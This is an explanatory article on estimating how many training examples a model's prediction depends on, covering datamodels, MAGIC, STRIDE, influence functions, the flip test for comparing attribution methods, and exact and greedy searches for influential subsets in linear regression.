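The size of the random subsets also affects what a datamodel can detect. Suppose that removing all four of the nearly identical trucks lowers the margin by 4, while removing any three does nothing. One truck then makes a difference only in subsets where the other three are absent. In subsets containing a random half of the training data, that happens about one time in eight, so an unpenalised datamodel gives each truck a weight of about 4/8 = 0.5. The four weights add up to 2, half of the true effect. With subsets of 75%, the other three are absent only one time in 64, and the total falls to 0.25. With subsets of 10%, they are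 absent about 73% of the time, and the total is nearly 12, about three times the true effect.

Datamodels fitted on small subsets of the training data better detect the effect of large groups of similar training images, while those fitted on large subsets do better when a prediction depends on only a few images. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated regression. For one test image, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets listed a set of near duplicates that the one fitted on 50% subsets had missed. No single subset size is best for every test image, so they trained networks on 10%, 20% and 75% of CIFAR-10 as well as on 50%.

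### Adding up the weights

The guided search trains 160 networks for each test image, and the check requires more. The search alone takes 48,000 networks for 300 images. Running it on all 10,000 test images would take 1.6 million, over five times as many as the datamodels needed.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut that needs no retraining. They sorted the weights from largest to smallest and added them until the sum exceeded the test image's average margin. The number of weights added is the predicted support size. If the margin is 2.0 and the largest weights are 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the running totals are 0.8, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2, so the predicted support size is 4.

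Across the 300 test images, these predictions correlated strongly with the estimates from the guided search. The shortcut is therefore a good way to rank test images by brittleness, or to choose which ones to run the guided search on. It does not give an upper bound on data support, because it doesn't involve retraining the model without the chosen images, and its predictions could be consistently too low or too high despite the strong correlation.

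Fitting the datamodels takes the most computation. At 17 seconds per network, training 300,000 networks takes about 59 days on one high-end chip. On a machine with eight chips, Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 a day and finish in about a week. They trained nearly four million networks across all subset sizes and both datasets. Standard regression software ran out of memory or failed to finish in a reasonable time, so they wrote a custom solver. The network they used trains in seconds, and the same procedure was not feasible for large models.

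### Estimates since 2022

Newer methods need far less computation for a single prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom give each training image an adjustable weight, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the image is missing. Their method, MAGIC, works backward through every step of a finished training run to calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss on one test image. The loss is a measure of error that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. MAGIC then estimates the effect of removing a group of images by adding up their individual effects, as in a linear datamodel. On CIFAR-10 this takes three to five times as long as training one network, or about 15 minutes on one chip.

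The total compute time rises with the number of test images, though, because each one needs its own backward pass. At 15 minutes each, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 104 days on one chip, longer than training the 300,000 networks for the datamodels.

MAGIC is also very accurate on the task for which Ilyas and Engstrom designed it. They repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training images and retrained with the same random seed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best older method they tested. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement over ten seeds in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* and got 0.91, which fell to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the images. Some decline is expected because MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full dataset, and the true response curves away from that line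 as more data are removed.

Half of the 2022 support estimates are 0.5% of the training set or less, a size that seems well within MAGIC's range. However, the high correlations may not carry over to a search for the support, which removes the most important images together and pushes the margin to zero. Neither paper tests that kind of removal, and a random removal of 500 images leaves most of the images that matter for any one prediction in place.

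MAGIC works with one fixed seed, so estimating a data support would also require averaging its predictions over many seeds, which Ilyas and Engstrom note is possible. With 20 seeds, this would take 60 to 100 training runs per test image, which is manageable for a single prediction but too many for a whole test set.

Chen and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed to score many test images. One backward pass can process a weighted mixture of test images as easily as a single image, so they run a small number of well-chosen mixtures and reconstruct the individual scores from the results. For 500 CIFAR-10 images and removals of 1%, their method, SPELL, reached a rank correlation of 0.34 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100. This is clearly better than the 0.22 from running the exact method on 50 of the images and using those results for the rest, but well below the 0.91 from giving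 every image its own pass.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sparse regression of datamodels but replaces the retraining, because it studies language models, which are too large to train thousands of times. It leaves one trained model unchanged and learns a small adjustment for each random subset of the training data, meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. It then measures how each adjustment changes the model's loss on a given text and fits an L1-penalised regression to those changes, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with margins. STRIDE attributed what models learned in pre-training more accurately than the strongest competing methods and was over 12 times faster.

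In their largest experiment, Dagli and colleagues had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million training examples, so the regression had thousands of times more unknowns than measurements. Such a regression can succeed only if very few examples matter. By their theory, the number of subsets needed is on the order of 600 for about 50 influential examples and more than 1,100 for 100, which exceeds the 1,000 they had. STRIDE is therefore promising for finding the examples behind a prediction that depends on few of them, but it is poorly suited to showing that a prediction depends on thousands.

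Researchers also use the retraining step of the guided search to evaluate attribution methods. They remove the training points that a method ranks highest, retrain, and count how many predictions flip. By 2026 this had become a standard test, according to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, which runs it on the same kind of network and the same dataset, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

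## Faster searches with influence scores, and how methods are compared

Ilyas and colleagues had to train 300,000 networks before they could search for data supports. Yang, Jain and Wallace need only one trained model, because for simple classifiers they can use calculus to quickly estimate the effect of removing each training point. They use logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a text by a parameter, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The model predicts "positive" if the probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

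### The influence of one training point

Let θ be the list of parameters, N the number of training points, and L(zᵢ, θ) the loss on training point zᵢ. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise

R(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The second term penalises large parameters, with a strength set by λ, and guarantees that R has a single lowest point.

Now add a small extra weight, ε, to the loss on one training point. The best parameters become θ̂(ε), which minimise R(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ). Setting ε to −1/N cancels the point's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At the lowest point all slopes are zero, so

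∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply R curves in each direction. Removing the point therefore shifts the parameters by about (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of f(x), the predicted probability for a test text x, gives the estimated change in that probability:

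influence score of zᵢ on x = (1/N) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

The gradient of the training loss, ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), describes how the training point pulls on the parameters. It is close to zero for a text that the model already fits well and large for one that it gets badly wrong. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The change is small where the loss curves steeply, because the other training points hold the parameters in place, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The last term, ∇f(x), determines how much that change affects the model's output for the test text. If the features are word counts, for example, changing the parameter for a word that x doesn't contain has no effect on f(x).

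For logistic regression, the score works out to

(1/N) · p(1 − p) · (pᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

where p and pᵢ are the predicted probabilities for the test text and the training text, and yᵢ is the training label, 1 or 0. Suppose there are 1,000 training texts, each described by a single number, and H is 0.2. The test text has x = 1 and p = 0.6, and a positive training text has xᵢ = 2 and pᵢ = 0.69. The score is then 0.24 × (−0.31) × 10 / 1,000, or about −0.0007. Removing this one text would lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.5993, and it would take about 135 texts like it to reach 0.5.

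Earlier versions of the formula used the gradient of the loss on x in place of ∇f(x). With two classes, this ranks the training points in the same order, or in reverse order if the prediction is wrong. Using the probability instead puts the scores in the same units as the distance to the threshold and allows the search to run without the correct label.

The choice of output matters much more for language models, whose responses can be many words long. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports an experiment on finding planted training examples by comparing gradients. Planted examples made up 34% of the top-ranked 5% of training examples when the output was the margin of the answer, but 15% when it was the loss on the response, not far above the 11% for a random ranking.

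### From scores to a set

The estimated effect of removing several points is the sum of their scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) derive this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* from the same formula, in which a group's pull is the sum of its members' pulls and nothing else depends on which points are removed. They compared these sums with the results of retraining and found that the sums ranked groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect.

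The first algorithm of Yang, Jain and Wallace works like the shortcut that adds up datamodel weights. It sorts the training points by score, starting with those whose removal moves the probability most towards the threshold, and adds up the scores until the estimated probability crosses the threshold. If that never happens, the algorithm returns no set. Broderick and colleagues had independently proposed a similar procedure for statistical estimates.

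All these scores describe the model trained on the full data. After the removal of a few hundred points, both the parameters and the Hessian would be different, so the second algorithm updates them and searches again:

1. Run the first algorithm and keep its result as the candidate set.
2. Shift the parameters by the estimated effect of removing the candidates.
3. Recompute the Hessian from the remaining training points, and use it to rescore the candidates.
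4. Sort the candidates by their new scores and add these up until the estimate crosses the threshold.
5. If this takes fewer points than before, make them the new candidate set and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Using the Hessian of the remaining points is known as a one-step Newton approximation. On most of their datasets, Koh and colleagues found that its results were very close to those of retraining. But it requires a new inverse Hessian for every group, so comparing many groups this way would be slow. The second algorithm avoids most of that work by applying the approximation only to the current candidates, and it stops after an average of 2.3 passes.

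Each pass can only discard candidates, so the second algorithm cannot find the smallest set if the first pass left out any of its points.

Both algorithms are fast. On a desktop processor, the first took 5 seconds for all 872 test reviews in a movie-review dataset, and the second took 239 seconds. The slowest experiment took about two seconds per test text. The guided search for images, by contrast, trained 160 networks for each test image.

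### Results on five text tasks

Yang, Jain and Wallace tested the algorithms on five tasks. The models had to predict whether a movie review was positive or negative, whether a tweet was positive or negative, whether a student essay had received an A, whether a text expressed joy or sadness, and whether a post contained hate speech. The training sets ranged from 6,920 movie reviews to 18,000 tweets. For each task, they trained one logistic regression on word counts and another on features from BERT, a 2018 language model that converts a text into a list of numbers.

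The table gives the average size of the sets, the share of test texts for which the search found a set, and the share whose predictions flipped when the classifier was retrained without that set.

| Task and features | Average size, first → second algorithm | Set found | Flipped, first algorithm | Flipped, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 247 → 151 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
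| Movie reviews, BERT | 484 → 303 | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Essays, word counts | 352 → 134 | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Essays, BERT | 484 → 135 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Emotion, word counts | 500 → 345 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Emotion, BERT | 524 → 327 | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Hate speech, word counts | 808 → 415 | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 546 → 239 | 53% | 49% | 44% |
| Tweets, word counts | 345 → 177 | 99% | 98% | 91% |
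| Tweets, BERT | 858 → 569 | 90% | 73% | 68% |

The second algorithm shrank the sets by 31% to 72%. The averages leave out every text for which the search found no set, so they make predictions look more brittle than they are. The figure of 134 for essays comes from only 12% of the test essays, presumably the most brittle ones.

Yang, Jain and Wallace attribute the low success rate on essays to the complexity of the task. The search may also contribute, because it adds up changes in probability. Only one essay in ten has an A, so the model probably gives most essays a very low chance of one. If that chance is 2%, the logistic curve is almost flat, so each removal seems to make very little difference, even though removals would have more effect as the probability rose. Extrapolating in a straight line from 2% to 50% requires about six times the true shift in the underlying sum that the model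 converts to a probability. A search that added up changes in that sum would not have this problem.

The paper states that removing a set and retraining "almost always" flips the prediction. This is fair for word counts, where retraining confirmed at least about nine in ten sets, but it overstates the results for BERT features. On the tweets, the second algorithm found sets for 90% of the test texts, but removing them and retraining flipped the prediction for only 68%, so about a quarter of the sets failed. The first algorithm's larger sets did somewhat better, flipping 73%.

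Shrinking the sets makes them more likely to fail, because a search that stops just past the threshold leaves no room for error. Ilyas and colleagues found the same problem with images and added 20% to their estimates. A similar allowance would probably make some of the failed sets here flip the prediction, but it would also loosen the upper bound on support size.

### The flip test

Researchers compare attribution methods with the flip test, also called the brittleness test. They remove the top k training points on each method's list, retrain, and count the flipped predictions. If removing one method's top k points flips more predictions than removing another's, the first method gives tighter upper bounds on support size.

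Yang, Jain and Wallace ran an early variant on the movie reviews. They removed between 50 and 3,000 of the top-ranked training reviews, retrained the model, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The probabilities moved further when reviews were ranked by influence on the prediction than when they were ranked by similarity of features or gradients, or removed at random.

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) introduced the version that later work adapted, in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*. They chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, 10 from each class, and allowed each method to remove up to 1,280 training images per test image. They used bisection rather than a fixed list of sizes. If removing all 1,280 images flips the prediction, the next trial removes 640, and the one after that removes either 320 or 960, depending on the result. Seven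 halvings narrow the range to 10 images. At each step they trained five networks and counted the prediction as flipped if at least three misclassified the image. This required 35 networks per test image and 3,500 per method.

Their own method finds the training images most similar to the test image without using any information about the classifier under study. It compares images using the internal features of a separate network, trained on the same photographs without their labels. To measure similarity, it fits a linear classifier that separates the test image from all the training images of its class, so the features that make the test image unusual count the most. It then ranks only the training images with the same label as the test image.

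With fewer than 500 removals, visual similarity flipped 23% of the test images. Datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks did equally well, and TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, flipped 16% when averaged over 20 networks. With up to 1,280 removals, visual similarity flipped 55%, datamodels 31% and TRAK 28%. Datamodels fitted to the full 300,000 networks still did best, but visual similarity found a set as small as theirs for 14 of the 100 images. Compared with datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks, it found a smaller set for 16 images. Trying several methods and keeping the smallest set that works can therefore give a tighter bound for a particular image than relying on one method.

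Singla and colleagues also tested 30 images from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes. Removing fewer than 16 training images flipped the prediction for 4 of the 30, and removing fewer than 130 flipped it for 16. These results are less certain because training took so much computation that they used only one network at each step. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so 130 is a tiny part of the dataset but about a tenth of a class.

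Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) adapted the test in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* so that the removed training points could come from any class. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) largely follow that setup but return to same-class candidates. They use 100 correctly classified test examples each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and 50 from RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. For CIFAR-10, they remove 200 to 1,200 images in steps of 200, retraining once at each size and stopping at the first flip. For RTE, they use a version of BERT as the classifier and remove between 20 and 120 examples.

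Their method scores a set of training points by how much uncertainty its absence creates. They approximate the network with a simpler statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction, and define the information loss from removing a set S as

½ log(v₋S / v)

where v is the variance at the test example with all the training data and v₋S is the variance without S. They build the set one point at a time, rescoring the rest after each choice, so the score of a near duplicate can change once its twin is gone.

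On Fashion-MNIST, this method and two faster approximations to it flipped more predictions than any competitor, regardless of how many examples were removed. They also led on CIFAR-10, but TRAK's curve mostly overlapped theirs. On RTE, a version of the influence formula with an approximate Hessian did best when few examples were removed, and this method caught up when more were removed. No method did best in every case, so a result on one dataset is weak evidence about which method will find the smallest supports on another.

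Versions of the removal test for language models count changed answers instead of misclassifications. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each person or thing the false facts were about, retrained the model, and counted how often it still repeated the falsehood. Attribution methods reduced the repetitions more than simpler baselines did. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* removes a larger set, 500 examples, before retraining Qwen3-8B.

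### What the flip test rewards

The test requires a lot of retraining. With 100 test images and six sizes, Tailor and colleagues needed up to 600 networks for each method and random seed. For eight methods and five seeds, that is up to 24,000 networks on CIFAR-10 alone. These networks can't be reused to test a new method, because it will choose different points to remove.

Stopping at the first flip saves some retraining but introduces a bias. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly in 90% of runs, whichever training points the experimenter removes. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one error in six tries is 47%, and after an error the image counts as flipped at every larger removal size too. Tailor and colleagues retrain with the same starting weights and data order, but Jordan found in experiments that fixing the seeds removes very little of the variation. Comparisons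 between methods remain useful because the bias affects all of them, but the share of predictions flipped is probably too high. Singla and colleagues reduced the bias on CIFAR-10 by averaging several networks at each size.

The linear datamodeling score is an alternative that takes less compute. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, use each method's scores to predict the outcomes, and calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes. They can reuse the same models for every method and test example. Dagli and colleagues used 256 random subsets to compare seven methods on 500 texts, for language models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. Their method scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and its closest competitor scored between 0.14 and 0.16.

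This score is a poor substitute for the flip test when the aim is to find small supports. Singla and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Networks used | Flipped with up to 1,280 removals | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity, same class | 1 | 55% | 0.08 |
| TRAK | 20 | 28% | 0.15 |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 31% | 0.24 |

The method that flipped the most predictions had the lowest correlation. A random subset leaves out helpful, harmful and irrelevant images, so predicting its effect requires reasonable scores for all of them, while the flip test depends only on the highest-ranked images.

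It also favours any method that selects training points from the test example's own class. Removing photographs of cats makes a network worse at recognising cats, even if the choice is mediocre. Singla and colleagues allowed 1,280 removals, more than a quarter of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class. They found that restricting their own method to the correct class clearly improved its results. Without the restriction, it would also remove similar-looking images from other classes, which tends to make the correct prediction more secure.

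This may partly explain a surprising result from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They ran the flip test on small networks trained on 500 images of digits or clothing, and some of the scores they tested came from untrained networks. Removing the images that these scores ranked highest flipped more predictions than removing images at random. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that untrained networks give useful scores. But gradients depend on labels even before training. If an untrained network gives ten classes equal probabilities, the part of the gradient product that depends on the labels is 0.9 for two images of the same class and −0.1 for two of different classes. A ranking based on gradients will therefore favour the correct class even though the network has learned nothing about the images.

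Restricting every method to same-class candidates, as Tailor and colleagues do, removes this advantage. But if the true support includes points from other classes, no method can find them. The restriction may also help some methods more than others. The information-loss score has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a training point that supports the correct answer from one that works against it. Among same-class candidates, most strongly connected points are likely to be supportive, which hides this weakness. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may have amplified their results.

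They also object that the test favours methods based on influence functions, which are designed to raise the loss directly, whereas their own method measures uncertainty and is only indirectly related to accuracy. This objection is weak if the goal is to estimate data support, since support is defined by making the model wrong and a good search should aim to do that. It is stronger when researchers use the flip test as a general measure of whether a method has identified the examples behind a prediction.

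An experiment with planted images supports the broader concern. Tailor and colleagues added a small black-and-white pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and mislabeled them. The trained network then misclassified nearly every test image with the pattern. For each of these test images, 50 of the planted training images were relevant. Information loss ranked all 50 at the top, and a simple comparison of the network's internal features found 98.5% of them. TRAK, which had nearly tied for first place in the flip test on the same dataset, found 0.9%, about as many as a random ranking. TRAK used only one network in both tests, though it normally averages over several.

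## Why a search can miss the smallest set

Nearly every search described so far scores the training points one at a time, sorts them, and adds up the scores. Such a search can miss a smaller set that would also flip the prediction. It is hard to say how often this happens for neural networks. Linear regression has exact formulas for the effect of any removal, but even there, the sum of the single-point effects can be very different from the effect of removing the points together.

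Most work on regression studies how many points an analyst must drop to change the sign of one coefficient. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, point out that measuring the brittleness of a single prediction is the same problem. A coefficient and a prediction are both weighted sums of the fitted parameters, so the same search finds the fewest removals that move either past a threshold.

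### Leverage

Suppose a model is trained on five points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with y = 12, 10, 10, 10 and 0. The least-squares line is y = 8.4 − 2.4x, so it predicts 8.4 at x = 0. The last point lies 3.6 below the line and pulls the line down.

For a prediction at x_test, the influence score of point i works out to

scoreᵢ = x_testᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

Here X is the table of inputs, with a column of ones for the intercept, ŷᵢ is the line's value at point i, and yᵢ is the actual value. The exact change in the prediction when point i is missing is

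scoreᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

Statisticians call hᵢ the leverage of point i, which is how far the line moves at that point when yᵢ rises by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the points add up to the number of parameters. In the example they are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 2 because the line has an intercept and a slope. The last point has an influence score of 0.72, but removing it raises the prediction by 0.72 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.8.

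Influence scores can rank points in the wrong order because they are too small by a factor that depends on each point's leverage. A point with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, which leaves it a small residual and therefore a low score. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that whenever two points differ in leverage, there are labels and a test input for which the top-scoring point is not the most influential one.

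Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. They scattered 1,000 points around the line y = −x and added one outlier at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope is close to +1 with the outlier and close to −1 without it. But the line fitted to all the points passes almost exactly through the outlier, so the outlier's influence score is tiny, and a search based on these scores removes an ordinary point instead.

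Leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is that number divided by the number of training points. Influence scores should therefore be least accurate in models with many parameters relative to training points. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that when a model has about as many parameters as training points, or more, influence scores often underestimate the effect of removals, even for logistic regression. They propose a rescaled score that is considerably more accurate and takes little extra computation.

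### Amplification, cancellation and masking

In linear regression, dividing every score by 1 − h gives perfect single-point effects almost for free. Adding these up still doesn't give the effect of removing a group, as the same five points show:

| Points removed | Sum of influence scores | Sum of exact single effects | Actual change at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | +0.72 | +1.80 | +1.80 |
| x = −2 | +0.24 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
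| x = −1 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| x = 2 and x = −1 | +0.88 | +2.03 | +2.03 |
| x = 2 and x = −2 | +0.96 | +2.40 | +1.60 |
| x = −2 and x = −1 | +0.40 | +0.83 | +3.27 |

The effect of removing two points together depends on their cross-leverage, which measures how far the line moves at one point when the y value of the other rises by one unit. The points at 2 and −1 have a cross-leverage of zero, so the effect of removing both is the sum of their separate effects. For the other two pairs, that sum is too high in one case and too low in the other.

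Removing the points at −2 and −1 together has nearly four times the sum of their individual effects. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. While both points are present, each reduces the effect of removing the other. Once the point at −2 is gone, the leverage of the point at −1 rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and its distance from the fitted line grows from 0.8 to 2.

Identical copies are the clearest case. If a dataset contains c copies of a point, each with leverage h, then

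(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

With three copies and a leverage of 0.2, this ratio is 3 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 6, so removing all three copies has six times the effect of removing one, not three times. The first removal contributes 1, the second 1.67 and the third 3.33, because each removal leaves the remaining copies with more leverage. With a leverage of 0.3 the ratio is 21, and it grows without limit as the leverage h approaches one third. This is the regression version of the example with four nearly identical trucks.

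The points at 2 and −2 show the opposite failure, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Removing either point raises the prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing only the point at 2. With all the data, the point at −2 lies 1.2 below the line and pulls it down. Without the point at 2, the line is flatter and passes 0.6 below the point at −2, so that point now pulls the line up. A search that adds up single effects would pick these two points first because their single effects are the largest.

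The pair with the largest actual effect is −2 and −1, although −1 ranks only third on its own. Statisticians call it masking when a point belongs to the most influential set of size k but does not rank among the top k individually. Huang and colleagues prove that masking can hide an effect completely. If two outliers have the same x value and nearly the same y value, the sum of their exact single effects approaches zero as they move farther from the rest of the data, because whichever outlier remains keeps the fitted line close to where it was. The effect of removing both does not shrink, and may be large enough to reverse the slope.

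### Removing one point at a time and refitting

One remedy is to remove the most influential point, refit the model, recompute every score, and repeat. Huang and colleagues trace this greedy search to a 1980 textbook on regression diagnostics. The search accounts for changes in leverage as it removes points, but it never puts a point back.

They compared it with other methods on six regressions in which dropping at most 1% of the data reverses the sign of a coefficient. A method failed if the sign stayed the same after they dropped the points it chose and refitted. Three of the datasets were synthetic: the single outlier described above, a cluster of ten outliers whose position reverses the overall trend (Simpson's paradox), and ten outliers beside 1,000 points with nearly the same x value. The three real datasets contained gene activity in 65,539 mouse cells, sale prices and pool areas of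 340 houses, and body measurements of about 130 sparrows.

Besides additive and greedy searches, the tests also covered two methods designed for regression. NetApprox, from Moitra and Rohatgi's *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022), tries many possible values of the other coefficients. Freund and Hopkins, in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023), ran commercial optimization software on the whole problem, with or without a good starting guess.

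| Method | One outlier | Simpson's paradox | Stacked points | Mouse cells | Houses | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add influence scores | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | found |
| Add exact single effects | found | missed | missed | missed | missed | found |
| Greedy, influence scores | missed | found | found | found | found | found |
| Greedy, exact effects | found | found | found | found | found | found |
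| NetApprox | found | found | found | found | found | missed |
| Optimization software | missed | missed | missed | missed | found | missed |
| Same, with starting guess | found | found | found | missed | found | missed |

Only the greedy search with exact effects passed every test. The exact effects include the factor 1/(1 − h), where h is a point's leverage, and this is enough to catch a single outlier. Refitting after each removal handles clusters, because the remaining members gain leverage and become more likely to be chosen next. The regression-specific methods did worse partly because they were designed to estimate how many points must be removed, not which ones. On the sparrow data, NetApprox estimated the number correctly but selected the wrong bird.

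On 75,000 simulated points with 50 variables, the greedy search took 76 seconds, NetApprox took an hour, and adding influence scores took 0.03 seconds.

A method passes these tests if it finds any set within the 1% limit, even one much larger than necessary. In the mouse data, the limit was 656 cells, but removing 172 was enough. Huang and colleagues chose this standard deliberately, because an analyst would be almost as worried to learn that three points out of 10,000 can reverse a conclusion as to learn that two can. But the difference matters for data support, which is the size of the smallest such set.

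Greedy search can also fail to find any set that changes a decision. In the five-point example, it removes the point at 2 and then the point at −1, which gives a prediction of 10.43. Removing the points at −2 and −1 would have given 11.67. If a decision depended on whether the prediction exceeded 11, removing those two points would change it, but greedy search would reach only 10.67 after three removals, with two points left.

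In Konrad and Kuschnig's five-point counterexample, the goal is to change the slope of a fitted line. The greedy search removes point A first because it has the largest single effect, and can't restore it later. But the best set of three consists of the three leftmost points. Each has a smaller effect than A on its own, but removing all three makes the line flat.

Removing two or three points out of five is a drastic change, but such failures also occur in some larger datasets. Moitra and Rohatgi regressed house values in 506 Boston census tracts on the share of land zoned for large lots, adjusting for crime. Their method erased the effect of zoning by removing 27% of the tracts, while the greedy search removed 90%. The 27% are all the tracts with any land zoned for large lots. Without them, the zoning variable is zero everywhere and any coefficient fits equally well. Moitra and Rohatgi use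 a lenient criterion that counts the effect as erased because zero is one of those coefficients.

Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which the greedy search with exact effects missed a set of 1% or less of the data. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much data one is willing to remove. Supports of image classifiers are hard to place on this scale because a support of 250 CIFAR-10 images is 0.5% of the training set but, if the images all come from one class, 5% of that class.

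For some problems, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that each item adds less as the set grows. With amplification, each item adds more, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing data probably doesn't have diminishing returns.

### Exact search in special cases

Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast exact method for regressions with one variable of interest. They first adjust this variable and the outcome for all other variables, and keep those adjustments fixed. Let x and y be the adjusted values and r the distance of a point above the fitted line. The slope then falls by exactly

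(sum of wᵢ over the removed points) / (T − sum of cᵢ over the removed points)

when a set of points is removed, where wᵢ = xᵢrᵢ, cᵢ = xᵢ², and T is the sum of cᵢ over all the points. The numerator measures how strongly the removed points pull the slope up, and the denominator measures how firmly the remaining points hold it in place. Each part is a plain sum, but their ratio isn't, and this is where amplification comes from.

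A technique published by Werner Dinkelbach in 1967 turns the ratio back into sums. It starts with a trial value η and checks whether any set of k points has a ratio above η. Multiplying through by the denominator changes this condition to the sum of wᵢ + ηcᵢ over the set exceeding ηT. The k points with the highest values of wᵢ + ηcᵢ give the largest sum, so they are the best candidates. The ratio for that set becomes the new η, and the process repeats until the set stops changing.

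Suppose the task is to find the best pair among four points with T = 14:

| Point | w | c | Score at η = 0 | Score at η = 0.625 | Score at η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.625 | 3.75 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5.125 | 5.75 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.125 | 4.75 |
| D | −6 | 3 | −6 | −4.125 | −3.75 |

At η = 0, the top two points are A and B, with a ratio of 5/8 = 0.625. At η = 0.625, the top two are B and C, with a ratio of 3/4 = 0.75. At η = 0.75, they are still B and C, so the search stops, and no pair has a higher ratio. A greedy search would start with A, which has the largest single effect (3/13, against 2/9 for B), and end with A and B.

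Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the procedure always ends at the best set. It matched exhaustive search in every small simulated problem they tried, with more than 10,000 repetitions of each design. Choosing 100,000 points out of a million took under a fifth of a second. They also ran it on data from trials of small loans. There, the greedy search usually came close to the largest possible effect but often chose different points, and in one trial an early mistake left it far short of that effect.

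The method works only when the effect is such a ratio, which rules out logistic regression and neural networks. When there are other variables to adjust for, its answer is exact only if those adjustments are held fixed, whereas a full refit would redo them after each removal.

Freund and Hopkins solve another special case exactly, the comparison of a treated group with an untreated one. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. To reduce it most with k removals, one drops the highest outcomes among the treated and the lowest among the untreated. The only remaining choice is how to divide the k removals between the groups, which can be done in at most k + 1 ways. The method handles millions of points, and a variant covers studies that measure both groups before and after the treatment.

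### How hard the general problem is

No comparable shortcut is known for regressions with many variables, and there is strong evidence that none exists. Moitra and Rohatgi studied a version of the problem that also allows removing a fraction of a point. They showed that an exact algorithm that works on every dataset needs a running time of roughly n to a power proportional to d, where n is the number of points and d is the number of variables. The result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve in the worst case.

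The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, which is finding the largest number of equations, out of n equations in d unknowns, that can all hold at once. Moitra and Rohatgi turn each equation into a data point so that one variable alone fits all the data perfectly. After some points are removed, that variable's coefficient can be zero only if the equations for the remaining points can all hold at once. Removing the fewest points needed to bring the coefficient to zero therefore leaves the largest solvable group of equations.

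There is also an exact algorithm whose running time is n to a power of order d³, where n is the number of training points and d is the number of variables. For a fixed d, this is far faster than trying all 2ⁿ subsets, but it is too slow in practice with even three or four variables. The hardness result leaves room for approximate answers, which are usually good enough, since it rarely matters whether a conclusion depends on 1% of the data or 2%.

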